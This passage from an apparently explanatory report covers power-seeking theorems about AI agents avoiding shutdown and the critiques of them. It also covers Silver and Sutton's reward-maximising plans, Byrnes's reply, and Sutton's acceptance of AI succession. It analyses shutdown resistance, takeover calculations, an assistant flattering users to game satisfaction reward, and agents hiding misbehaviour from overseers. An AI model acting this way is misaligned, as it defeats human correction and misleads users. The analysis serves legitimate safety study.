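- **States with more options tend to have more POWER.** This holds at every discount factor.
- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** This also holds at every discount factor, but under stricter conditions on which states each action can lead to.
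- **Agents that maximise long-run average reward tend to settle where there are more places to settle.** Here only the final states or cycles have to match, so the result covers many more environments.

The result about average reward covers shutdown. An MDP often represents shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave. If the agent could settle in at least two other states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The same reasoning can favour good behaviour, such as not smashing a vase, because smashing it would leave the agent with fewer options.

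Gaining POWER is not always optimal, however. In one small environment in the paper, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. When rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the action that leads to less POWER is optimal twice as often as the other, because seeking more POWER is usually a detour.

The theorems also don't cover resource acquisition. An early draft claimed that farsighted optimal agents will usually acquire resources, but the published paper only conjectures that they will do so to the detriment of other agents. In a review below Turner's post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth explained why this is hard to prove. An ordinary MDP treats the whole world as one state, with no separate parts for an agent to own, use up or take from someone else. Wentworth compared the real world to a strategy game in which a few resource counts determine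 what players can build later, and thought a theory of convergence should start from that structure. Turner replied that Wentworth was right.

### Agents that don't optimise

Real agents rarely find optimal policies, and an agent can't use options it doesn't know how to reach. Turner and colleagues noted that some policy would have the reader pick the winning lottery ticket, but this hardly gives the reader the power to win. In an appendix, they described an environment with five end states, two of which can each be reached only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. If each end state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random gets 1/2 on average, one that knows how to reach the three easy end states gets 3/4, and an optimal agent gets 5/6. The agent with partial knowledge has more usable power on the branch with fewer end states, so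 it would seek power in a different place from an optimal agent.

Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing its goal can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another. In the three-room example, with the same rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, suppose an agent picks at random among the end states with a reward of at least 3. Averaged over all 24 arrangements of the rewards, the agent is equally likely to choose each end state, so it stays on three quarters of the time. An agent that seeks the worst end state also stays on in 18 of the 24 arrangements. The result depends on most of the end states being behind the hall, and on the agent's choice following the rewards when they are rearranged.

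They applied this to policies learned in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where most of what a player can reach lies outside the first room. A training method that can steer the player to many of those places will take it out of the first room for most goals. A method too weak to do this leaves the player in the first room whatever the goal, so it isn't retargetable in this way and the theorem doesn't cover it. In this respect, the theorem becomes more relevant as training improves.

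In *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of Google DeepMind took account of what an agent learns in training. They assumed that the agent had learned one of the goals that fit the rewards it received. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation.

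In the three-room example, an agent that has never visited the rooms or the off state could have learned any arrangement of their rewards, so the figure of 75% applies again. If training included the off state and taught the agent to value it, that rules out many of those arrangements. The result therefore assumes that training does not settle how the agent values shutdown. This is plausible for situations nobody anticipated, but less so for shutdown, because developers know about that problem and can train for it.

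### How the RL field received the work

The paper had to persuade RL reviewers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. By Turner's account, an earlier submission there received two extremely positive reviews and one very negative one. He agreed that the negative review had found real shortcomings and said he had since fixed them. He also planned to wait until the argument had passed peer review before sending it to LeCun and the other debaters. NeurIPS accepted the rewritten version in 2021, with keywords covering theory and RL and planning. Its acceptance suggests that the reviewers found the theorems sound and interesting, but they could have thought so without sharing the worry about AI.

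Among the authors, Tadepalli fits this report's definition of a mainstream RL researcher. He had published on RL since the 1990s, including on agents that maximise average reward. He also supervised Turner's doctorate at Oregon State University, according to Turner's interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research. In the acknowledgements, Turner credits Smith with the code that calculated POWER in small environments, Shah with detailed feedback and Critch with critiques that significantly improved the work. He doesn't specify what Tadepalli contributed. Given his earlier research, Tadepalli may have worked on the theorems about average reward, but this is a guess.

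The paper also drew on established RL research. Peter Dayan, Richard Sutton, David Silver and others had worked on value functions that cover many goals, which can reveal states that are valuable for most of those goals. Researchers had also built agents that look for bottlenecks, such as doorways, because many tasks require passing through them. Turner and colleagues applied similar mathematics to agents that can be switched off.

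### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

Turner himself made the most damaging objection to applying the theorems to trained agents. In 2022, he published the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In May 2023, he added a note to the top of his post on the theorems, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that the post gave a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of what reward functions do in RL.

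In the theorems, the reward function is the agent's goal by definition. During training, it is only a source of numbers for adjusting the policy. The simplest policy-gradient algorithm changes the policy's parameters after each action like this:

change = step size × return × direction that makes the action more likely

A high return makes the action that led to it more likely in similar situations, and a return of zero changes nothing. The learning algorithm doesn't require the policy to represent reward or pursue it. A robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin may learn to look for rubbish, carry it and drop it. If someone then shows the robot how to increase the reward counter directly, those habits give it no reason to do so. The algorithm also can't reinforce an action that the agent never tries, even if the optimal policy includes it.

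This undermines any inference from "most reward functions make X optimal" to "most reward functions will train an agent to do X". Turner and colleagues said from the start that their results didn't prove that superintelligent agents would seek power. But they expected the main conclusions to generalise, since RL researchers try to bring learned policies closer to optimal ones. Better algorithms do this in the situations that training covers. Those situations usually won't include a chance to disable an off switch, so progress on ordinary tasks may do little to bring an agent's behaviour there closer to optimal.

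The objection is weaker for agents that choose actions by searching for the outcome with the highest value, as chess programs do and as LeCun's proposed machines would. These agents have an explicit goal while running. A policy without such a search could still learn to pursue something, and staying on may help it succeed. Turner's argument therefore changes the question from which rewards favour power-seeking to which goals and habits training produces. He thought the 2022 paper treated reward functions more realistically. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still relies on the theorems but includes his warning and says that whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost is an open question.

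### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusions drawn from it. He first examined the theorems in a working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and his 2026 paper concentrates on the version by Turner and colleagues. He argues that a theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't support the claim that agents will try to disempower humanity. The theorem could explain why people would struggle to stop an agent that was already trying to do this, but not why the agent would try in the first place. Being well placed to achieve one's goals also helps with goals such as benefiting humanity, saving whales or drinking green tea.

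An agent may not have to take control from people to keep its own options open. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that advanced agents may well tend to preserve options but doubts that this would lead them to disempower people. Disempowering people could also close off options, because a world with fewer independent agents offers fewer ways to interact with them. This is a fair point about an agent that values variety for its own sake, but it is weaker against one that keeps its options open to protect a single plan, because people who might interfere with that plan threaten it.

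Thorstad also describes a trick that seems to solve the shutdown problem. Designers could replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent could move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If all the rewards in the three-room example were independent, a Dreamland with 1,000 states would contain the best end state 1,000 times out of 1,003. The same counting that predicts shutdown avoidance therefore implies that almost every agent should enter Dreamland.

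A defender of the theorems could accept this, but then the danger has a simple fix. The more sensible reply is that an agent with goals in the outside world would see all the sheep-counting states as equivalent. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but points out that accepting it means giving up the counting argument. If 1,000 states can count as one, we can't use the number of states in the model to judge how likely the agent is to accept shutdown. We would have to assume which differences the agent cares about, and the theorems were meant to avoid such assumptions about its goals.

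His last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if they were rearranged. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four acts, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. That is the same three quarters as in the room example, but it doesn't mean the person has a 75% chance of being a criminal, because neither upbringing nor training assigns values at random.

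Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that finding one without bad incentives may be difficult. In his post, Turner compared the situation to learning that typing random strings usually blows up a computer and kills the user. Someone who learned this would not calmly start typing a thesis just because a thesis isn't random. The comparison is a good argument for finding out what causes the explosions, but it doesn't show how likely a thesis is to cause one, and the argument for catastrophe depends on that probability.

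### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney agrees with Thorstad that the theorems are too narrow to establish a general claim about power, but he thinks the claim contains some truth. He uses decision trees, so his agents can maximise expected utility over final outcomes instead of a discounted sum of rewards. A random process sets their utilities without favouring any outcome in advance. An agent has more power at a given point if it can bring about a larger set of lotteries (probability distributions over the outcomes), and Tarsney defines "larger" in four ways.

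| How option A gives more power than option B | How often random agents choose A over B |
| --- | --- |
| A offers every lottery that B does, and more | More often than not |
| A also extends B's set in every direction | Almost always |
| A would contain B's set if outcomes swapped names | At least as often as not |
| A would extend B's set in every direction if outcomes swapped names | More often than not |

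Survival usually fits the top row, because a surviving agent can still act, and by choosing to do nothing it can bring about roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed. Free information fits too, at least in the weak sense that it never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can ignore it. Money and computing power might extend an agent's options in every direction, though Tarsney admits that this takes more idealisation. An agent in that position would accept at least a small risk to gain the extra power.

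These definitions often can't rank the options an agent has. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the rest at about 8%. An agent that finds one outcome terrible (utility 0) and the rest excellent (utility 1) gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and about 0.92 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second.

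An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants help reaching the best outcome. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. For some pairs, predicting the choice requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

The problem largely disappears when an agent can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent wants, no other position has higher expected utility. Near-absolute power is almost as good, because expected utility changes smoothly with the options available. The results therefore predict behaviour better for a superhuman agent with a good chance of taking control than for an agent with many rivals. For an agent with many rivals, seeking power is risky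 and may require it to give up other things it wants.

Even then, the agent has to compare attempting a takeover with leaving things alone. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an agent that expects 0.6 from leaving things alone should try only if its chance of success is above 60%, while one that expects 0.05 should try at any chance above 5%. Goals that are easy to satisfy in ordinary ways therefore make a takeover less attractive, and so do heavy penalties for failure.

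Tarsney also leaves open whether one agent's power has to come at another's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, but each would give way to anyone who suggested something else, so each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Conflict arises when they want different things and won't defer. The case for catastrophe therefore depends on a reason to expect AI systems' goals to conflict with people's, and Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems will have anything close to random goals.

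### What the theorems leave designers to do

Russell's coffee robot had already shown that an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without an evolved survival instinct. The theorems extend this from one goal to most reward functions in certain environments, but they can't establish how likely a real system is to have a goal that gives it such a reason.

These results are more useful as a guide to what a goal has to contain. In the three-room example, adding 0.5 to the reward for being off cut the share of reward functions that favour staying on from 75% to 27%. With 1,000 rooms whose rewards are all independent, the same bonus leaves the share at about 50%, because at least one room is almost certain to have a reward close to 1. A bonus of 1 makes shutdown optimal however many rooms there are, but the agent then switches itself off immediately and does no work. Designers want an agent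 that works until someone asks it to stop and then stops. They therefore have to make its preference for shutdown depend on whether people have asked for it, without giving the agent a reason to prevent or provoke the request.

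## What do the plans for reward-maximising AI say about the danger?

Mainstream RL researchers wrote the field's two best-known plans for reward-maximising AI, and both plans start from a premise that Omohundro and Bostrom would recognise. The first, from 2021, does not discuss the danger. The second, from 2025, discusses it for about a page and proposes a remedy that works only if people notice a bad reward in time and can still change it.

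### The pebble collector

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that we can see all the abilities that make up intelligence as ways for an agent to get more reward. All four worked at DeepMind, and Singh had worked on the playroom agent of 2004.

Silver and colleagues began with a squirrel that acts only to avoid hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them, and mislead other animals about the hiding places so that they don't steal the nuts. Anything that does well in a complex world needs such abilities, so designers don't need a separate objective for each one. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, received a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game, yet it learned openings, tactics and endgames. Silver and colleagues conjectured that a powerful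 RL agent in a rich enough world would acquire general intelligence in the same way, though they did not guarantee how fast it would learn.

They also thought that the choice of reward might hardly affect which abilities an agent needs. Suppose an agent earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may need to understand tides, persuade people to help, use vehicles, quarry new pebbles, invent technologies or build a corporation. A different reward would require much the same abilities. This is the usefulness claim behind instrumental convergence, and most of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list have counterparts in the paper.

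| Bostrom's convergent means | Counterpart in *Reward is enough* |
| --- | --- |
| Resources | Quarrying pebbles and building a corporation to collect them |
| Better technology | Inventing new ways to collect pebbles |
| Cognitive enhancement | Learning throughout life, because no agent can start with all the knowledge it will need |
| Self-preservation | Fleeing lions and telling crocodiles from logs |
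| Keeping the same final goal | None |

Silver and colleagues used the word from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis when they suggested that how intelligent an agent becomes may often be "orthogonal" to its goal.

"Reward Is Enough" explains where abilities come from, while Bostrom predicted what agents would do with them. In the pebble example the two are hard to separate, because the reward that produces the abilities can also make it worthwhile to avoid shutdown. Suppose the agent collects one pebble per step, has a discount factor of 0.99, and faces a 1% chance at each step that someone will switch it off for good. Its expected return is about 50, but would be 100 if nobody could switch it off. The agent would therefore do better to spend up to 34 steps collecting nothing if that removed the risk from then on.

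"Reward is enough" does not discuss the danger. Its closing discussion answers six common questions about the hypothesis, such as which environment to use and whether reward gives an agent enough information to learn from, but none concerns safety. Silver and colleagues called a reward for collecting pebbles "seemingly innocuous" to show that even such a reward demands intelligence. They also described a kitchen robot whose reward for cleanliness might come from occasional human inspection, but did not consider that the robot might clean only what the inspector looks at. Amodei and colleagues had warned about this kind of cleaning robot five years earlier.

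### Is one number enough?

The early replies mostly disputed whether the hypothesis was true. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat called it "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objected that the evidence consisted of solutions that happened to be consistent with it. He has a point, because one can describe almost any behaviour as maximising some reward. Silver and colleagues had acknowledged this and said they were making a stronger claim, that abilities would arise from rewards nobody had chosen to produce them. AlphaZero supports that claim for board games, but not for language or social life. If Roitblat is right, the plan will not produce general intelligence, and there is less reason to worry about the results.

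Other RL researchers did raise safety in a reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022). They work on multi-objective RL, in which an agent receives several rewards and the designers decide how to balance them. They argued that a single reward number cannot account for all of intelligence, and that even if it could, agents trained on one would carry an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour. Three of them also presented the argument to AI safety researchers in a post, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*.

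If designers subtract 1,000 from the pebble collector's reward for injuring someone, a plan that injures one person and brings in 1,001 extra pebbles is still worth carrying out. A larger penalty only increases the number of pebbles needed to outweigh an injury. With separate rewards for pebbles and safety, designers can rule that no number of pebbles makes up for an injury. But almost every action carries some tiny risk of injury, so an agent that always put safety first would do nothing except reduce that risk. Designers would have to say how much risk is acceptable, and a single reward already contains that kind of trade-off. Silver and colleagues had already argued that one number can represent weighted objectives and different attitudes to risk. The strength of the multi-objective approach is that it keeps the trade-off visible and lets people revise it without rebuilding the whole reward.

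### From human data to experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton turned the hypothesis into a research programme. They argued that AI trained on human text is approaching the limit of what people know in mathematics, coding and science, and that agents would have to learn the rest for themselves. Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more using RL.

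In their account, future agents would act within long streams of experience instead of short conversations. A health assistant might follow someone's sleep and diet for months, and a science agent might spend years looking for a new material. Such agents would use computers and laboratory equipment and plan with a learned world model, as LeCun's proposed machines would. They might also reason in some form other than human language. Individual steps could bring no benefit, or even do harm, in the short term, as long as they contributed to later success.

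These features remove several of the usual reasons for doubting that instrumental convergence applies to RL. For example, a chess program has no action that affects its power supply, but an agent with general access to computers might. Silver and Sutton also want agents that model their world, plan ahead and keep learning, all of which Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assumed in their argument about reward tampering.

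Silver and Sutton also want to change where reward comes from. When language models are trained, an expert usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the model can't discover a strategy that the expert doesn't appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens afterwards. The many possible signals they list include exam results, carbon dioxide levels, profit, visits and likes. Likes and visits are similar to the clicks that, according to LeCun, Facebook had to stop maximising.

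Because no single signal would serve every user, Silver and Sutton sketched a reward function that adapts to the person:

reward = f(events in the environment, interactions with the user; θ)

Here f is a neural network with adjustable weights θ. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and if they want to learn Spanish, it might return their exam results. The agent learns to maximise this reward, while a second process adjusts θ so that users report being more satisfied. Silver and Sutton called this bi-level optimisation and thought a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of autonomous learning.

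### The passage on risk

Silver and Sutton listed job losses and misuse under the heading "Consequences", then discussed risks from the agents themselves. They wrote that an agent pursuing long-term goals autonomously gives people fewer opportunities to intervene, so it "requires a high bar of trust and responsibility". Systems that move away from human data and human ways of thinking may also be harder to interpret. They acknowledged that learning from experience will increase certain safety risks and that a safe transition surely needs more research. They thanked Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the power-seeking theorems, for comments on the essay.

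They then claimed three possible safety benefits.

**Agents can adapt.** A fixed system may not notice that the world has changed, while an agent that keeps learning could adjust to a pandemic or work around broken hardware. It could also recognise that its behaviour is upsetting people and change it. However, the reward determines how the agent responds to people's distress, and it could either stop or hide whatever upset them. Working around broken hardware is also uncomfortably close to working around an off switch, since either one stops the agent from earning reward.

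The most important of the three claims is that people can correct the reward. Silver and Sutton illustrated it with Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, whose reward function they said could change in response to signs of human concern "before paperclip production consumes all of the Earth's resources". They compared this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system. They added that, as with human goal-setting, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". The comparison is fair for agents about as capable as their supervisors, but it is less reassuring about the superhuman agents the essay predicts.

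Waiting for physical experiments may slow down AI that improves itself, since a new drug still needs trials, however clever its designer. The delay is much shorter in software and mathematics. AlphaProof, for example, generated a hundred million proofs by interacting with a formal proving system, which required no physical experiments.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who had criticised LeCun's design, published a reply that April. He agreed that the most powerful future AI may well consist of RL agents that learn continually, but disagreed that Silver and Sutton had a workable plan for making them care about people.

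Byrnes started with two familiar ways an RL agent can go wrong. The reward may fail to capture what its designers want, or the agent may learn aims that differ from the reward. Engineers normally deal with both by training an agent, watching it misbehave, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes expected this to keep working until agents are capable enough to hide their misbehaviour or prevent people from changing them. From then on, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that the reward is right, and people may not get another attempt.

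Byrnes also argued that such agents are callous by default. An agent that learns entirely from rewards like profit or exam results will treat people as it treats everything else in its environment, and will be helpful or deceptive depending on which earns more reward. He thought our experience with people and chatbots misleads us into finding this implausible. The people we deal with have social instincts, such as compassion and a wish to be liked, and chatbots get most of their manners from imitating human text, with comparatively little RL on top. An agent that learned nearly all its behaviour through RL would have neither source of decency unless its designers supplied one.

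This argument is strongest for an agent trained from scratch. Silver and Sutton's essay also allows for agents that start from a language model, as AlphaProof started from human proofs, and such an agent might keep some of the model's good behaviour. Nobody knows how much of it would remain after years of further reward maximisation.

Finally, Byrnes argued that the user-guided reward does not escape these problems. Once human feedback is part of the reward, an agent can get more reward by changing the feedback. Adjusting the reward function in response to complaints automates the same trial and error that he expected to fail. He did not think the problem was insoluble. He suggested working out how the brain produces social instincts and building something similar into an AI's reward function, which he described as a promising line of research and not a finished plan.

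### An agent that wants a good report

A simple case shows where Byrnes is right. Suppose a fitness assistant's reward combines its user's measured fitness with the user's reported satisfaction, which has weight w. Each week, the assistant can either coach the user honestly or flatter them and recommend easy exercise.

| Strategy | Measured fitness | Reported satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest coaching | 0.6 | 0.6 |
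| Flattery | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Honest coaching gets a reward of 0.6 whatever the weight w on the report, and flattery gets 0.3 + 0.6w. Flattery therefore scores higher once the report makes up more than half of the reward. A designer who knew these numbers would choose a lower weight.

In Silver and Sutton's scheme, however, the second process chooses the weight, w, with the aim of satisfying users. Reported satisfaction is 0.6 when w is below one half and 0.9 when it is above, so the process raises w and makes the problem worse. The scheme can correct mistakes that people notice and dislike, such as a planet filling up with paperclips, but not a mistake that improves the reports.

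Long streams of experience give Silver and Sutton a partial answer, because users tend to find out eventually. Suppose the reward is the report alone, and each week there is a probability q that the user discovers the flattery and gives the assistant nothing from then on. Honesty has the higher return if q is above about 5.6% at a weekly discount factor of 0.9, or above about 0.5% at 0.99. A patient agent has more to lose by being caught, but also more to gain by avoiding detection, since at 0.99 permanent undetected flattery has a return of 90, compared with 60 for honest coaching.

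Designers might use the user's report only to adjust the reward function, and not as part of the agent's own reward, so that the agent has no direct reason to flatter anyone. But an agent that plans to maximise reward as currently defined has a reason to prevent adjustments, and one way to do that is to keep the user content. Silver and Sutton mention an alternative in a footnote, which is to view human feedback as the agent's overall objective. An agent with that objective has no reason to protect its current reward function, but it does have a reason to influence the feedback. A learning algorithm that ignored the adjustments, as Q-learning ignores interruptions, might avoid both problems, but Silver and Sutton do not propose one.

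### The best answers to Byrnes

One commenter on Byrnes's reply suggested that companies may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable agents. Cheating makes an agent less useful, as users of OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had found, so companies have a commercial reason to develop tools that would also help with alignment. Byrnes agreed that they would probably fix those models' dishonesty with ordinary methods, but worried about later systems in which RL plays a much larger part. Another commenter thought fixes tend to hold in the cases people test and fail in more extreme ones. The commercial argument is convincing for cheating that customers can detect, but companies have little commercial reason to remove flattery that customers enjoy.

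Another objection was that RL might give an agent a collection of habits and aversions, as it seems to have done in people. Most mathematicians, for example, would refuse a drug that made them feel as if they had proved a great theorem. This objection resembled Turner's point that reward shapes a policy without necessarily becoming its goal. Byrnes answered that it makes little difference whether an agent is callous from habit or from calculation. He added that unfamiliar situations soon become familiar to an agent that never stops learning, because it trains on each new experience. If it stumbles on a way to control its reward, the learning algorithm can reinforce that too.

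Byrnes allowed two exceptions: irreversible actions and situations that the agent deliberately avoids. The mathematician who refuses the drug is an example of the second. So an agent might protect its values, good or bad, by avoiding experiences that would change them. Protecting its values is the one item on Bostrom's list with no counterpart in *Reward is enough*.

Byrnes's own proposal drew the hardest questions. A commenter asked what designers would do if the world changed faster than they could edit an AI's reward function. Byrnes replied that people might have to trust an AI with human-like social instincts, much as each generation trusts the next. The commenter objected that later generations have so far managed to fix their predecessors' mistakes, whereas a powerful AI might make mistakes that nobody could undo. Byrnes agreed that this was bad and defended the idea only as possibly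 the least bad option. His criticism of Silver and Sutton is therefore more convincing than his alternative, as he more or less admits.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Both authors have since founded companies to pursue these ideas. Silver left Google DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through RL. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed round ever in Europe. Sovereign AI, a British government investment programme, also invested. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

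Sequoia Capital, one of the investors in Ineffable Intelligence, described the company's plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. The company is building a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, without pre-training or imitating people. This goes further in avoiding human data than AlphaProof, which started from human proofs. Byrnes's argument is strongest for this kind of agent. Any concern the superlearner had for people would have to come from its reward or its environment.

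The same design would remove one suspected source of danger. Bengio thinks language models learn a drive for self-preservation from human text, which a superlearner would not have. If a superlearner still resisted shutdown, imitation could not explain it. A superlearner would therefore be a much cleaner test of instrumental convergence than any language model, though running that test on a superintelligent system would be worrying.

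Index Ventures, another investor, quotes Silver in *The Superlearner* as wanting the company to represent "the best of humanity, for humanity". The passage he wrote with Sutton in 2025 is much more informative about how he sees the hazard than this broad aspiration. They wrote that autonomy increases some risks, that more research is necessary, and that people can often correct a bad reward as they go.

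The hiring reported by Kahn is relevant to the last of the three safety benefits. Junhyuk Oh, who will run RL at Ineffable, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new RL algorithms, and Kahn expects the company to automate more of its research in this way. Sequoia Capital's announcement also places the superlearner "in a world built to teach it". If that world is a simulation, the agent could gain experience as fast as the computers allow, and slow physical experiments would do little to limit its progress.

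### Oak Lab

Sutton doubts that anyone can build such a world. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, he argued that the real world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulation, so an agent must keep learning wherever it is. He and Javed, his former student, had left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, the company wants to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts. Javed acknowledged that this is impossible with current technology but thought it could be feasible in five to ten years.

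Their main technical problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it learns something new. Sutton proposes giving every weight in the network its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change, and adding fresh random units so that the network can keep learning. He wants a mind that keeps its own knowledge correct and consistent. Engineers do this for today's language models by correcting them in training and then freezing the weights.

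Freezing a model's weights also has a safety benefit that did not come up in the interview. Engineers can test a frozen model and then release that same model. An agent that keeps changing its weights may behave differently a month later, and Sutton and Javed expect many copies of such an agent to learn different things from different experiences. Oak Lab wants to end the separation between training and use that LeCun found reassuring in 2019.

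Safety came up in the interview only when one of the hosts asked whether success would make humans irrelevant. "I don't think that's true at all," Sutton answered, adding that the world would become more exciting and interesting for people. He has other reasons for being relaxed, including his belief that we need not fear succession, the passing of power from present-day humans to AI or augmented humans. As an example of animal intelligence, he said that a squirrel can always get into a bird feeder, whatever obstacles people put in its way. The same example could also illustrate Russell's concern that a capable AI would get around human attempts to stop it.

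## Why does Richard Sutton expect AI to gain power and not fear it?

Sutton expects power to pass to AI, or to people augmented by it, because he thinks resources flow to the most intelligent and no world authority exists to prevent that. He doesn't fear the change because he regards AIs as humanity's offspring and thinks that trying to control them would do more harm. His forecast is closer to Bostrom's than to LeCun's, and he differs from Bostrom mainly on whether this shift in power would be a disaster.

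### The argument for succession

In September 2025, Sutton gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. Humanity has no government that gives it a unified point of view, and no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
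4. Over time, "the most intelligent things around would gain resources and power".

Patel accepted all four. The conclusion is broader than it sounds. It covers both a world run by AI alone and one run by people who have enhanced their own minds, and someone who dreads the first might be happy with the second.

Sutton's claim about power looks like instrumental convergence, but it describes something else.

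| | Instrumental convergence | Sutton's claim about power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | An agent's reasons for choosing certain means | Who holds resources in the long run |
| Role of intelligence | Lets an agent see which means help with its goal | Gives an advantage over everyone less intelligent |
| How AI gains power | The agent seeks it | By any route, including people handing it over |
| Evidence against it | Capable agents with goals that don't pursue such means | Less intelligent beings that keep control of more intelligent ones indefinitely |

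An AI could try to gain power and fail. Russell's coffee robot has a reason to disable its off switch, but someone may still unplug it. AI could also gain power without seeking it. Suppose AI fund managers start with 1% of the world's capital, which grows by 10% a year, while human managers have the other 99%, which grows by 3%. After about 70 years, the AIs manage half of all capital, even if none of them sought power. Zador and LeCun's point about orangutans doesn't rule this out, because they denied only that intelligence brings a drive to dominate.

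The clients in this example still own the money, though, and can dismiss the AI managers. If they moved about 6.4% of the AIs' funds to human managers every year, the AIs' share would stay near 1%. But a client who leaves the money with the AIs ends up richer, so somebody would have to make every client move it. Sutton's argument therefore depends heavily on the lack of a world authority. It doesn't depend on instrumental convergence, although agents that seek resources would presumably get them sooner.

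### Why he welcomes it

Sutton told Patel that the universe has had four great stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. He called people, animals and plants "replicators", which can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. He said designers will understand the minds they make and can therefore change them in new ways and at different speeds. He thinks people can choose to see these minds as offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified.

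Sutton's claim about understanding fits poorly with the agents he wants to build. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he described a mind at MIT that starts with nothing specific to the world and learns from experience. He hopes its core design will fit into about five pages of code. People might understand the code very well and still have little idea what the agent had learned. He and Silver had acknowledged this risk.

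Patel objected that kinship isn't enough reason to hand over the future, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would be comfortable handing it to them. Sutton answered that most people already have no say over nuclear weapons or nation states. He thinks the current situation is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel replied that a Russian who was tired of the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of change would follow.

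They then discussed whether to give AI good values. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said that parents teach their children honesty without having settled what true morality is. Sutton accepted that people teach children general principles, and added that any change should be voluntary. So he doesn't object to every attempt to shape an AI's values, but he doubts that anyone has the authority to decide what they should be.

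In RL, however, designers have to choose a reward even if they don't want to impose values. Earlier in the interview, Sutton called the reward function "arbitrary" and gave two examples: winning for a chess player, and perhaps getting nuts for a squirrel. Children are born with their own pleasures and pains, but an RL agent gets its reward from its designers, and choosing to reward profit is no more neutral than choosing to reward honesty.

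Sutton also argues against off switches by comparing AIs to children. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* quotes him asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Few would, because a child's life matters for its own sake, but whether an AI's existence does is a separate question. Sutton himself made a similar distinction at a Toronto conference in June 2023. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said that some AIs might be more like citizens than tools, but that self-driving vehicles should not have such autonomy.

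### How his view has changed since 2015

Sutton has held most of these views since at least January 2015, when he spoke at a Puerto Rico conference on the future of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) lists Stuart Armstrong, who later worked on safe interruptibility, among the attendees. In his slides, *Creating Human-level AI*, Sutton put the chance that people would eventually create human-level AI at about 90%, and the chance that they would do so by 2040 at 50%. He wrote that the "hard problem" was sharing power.

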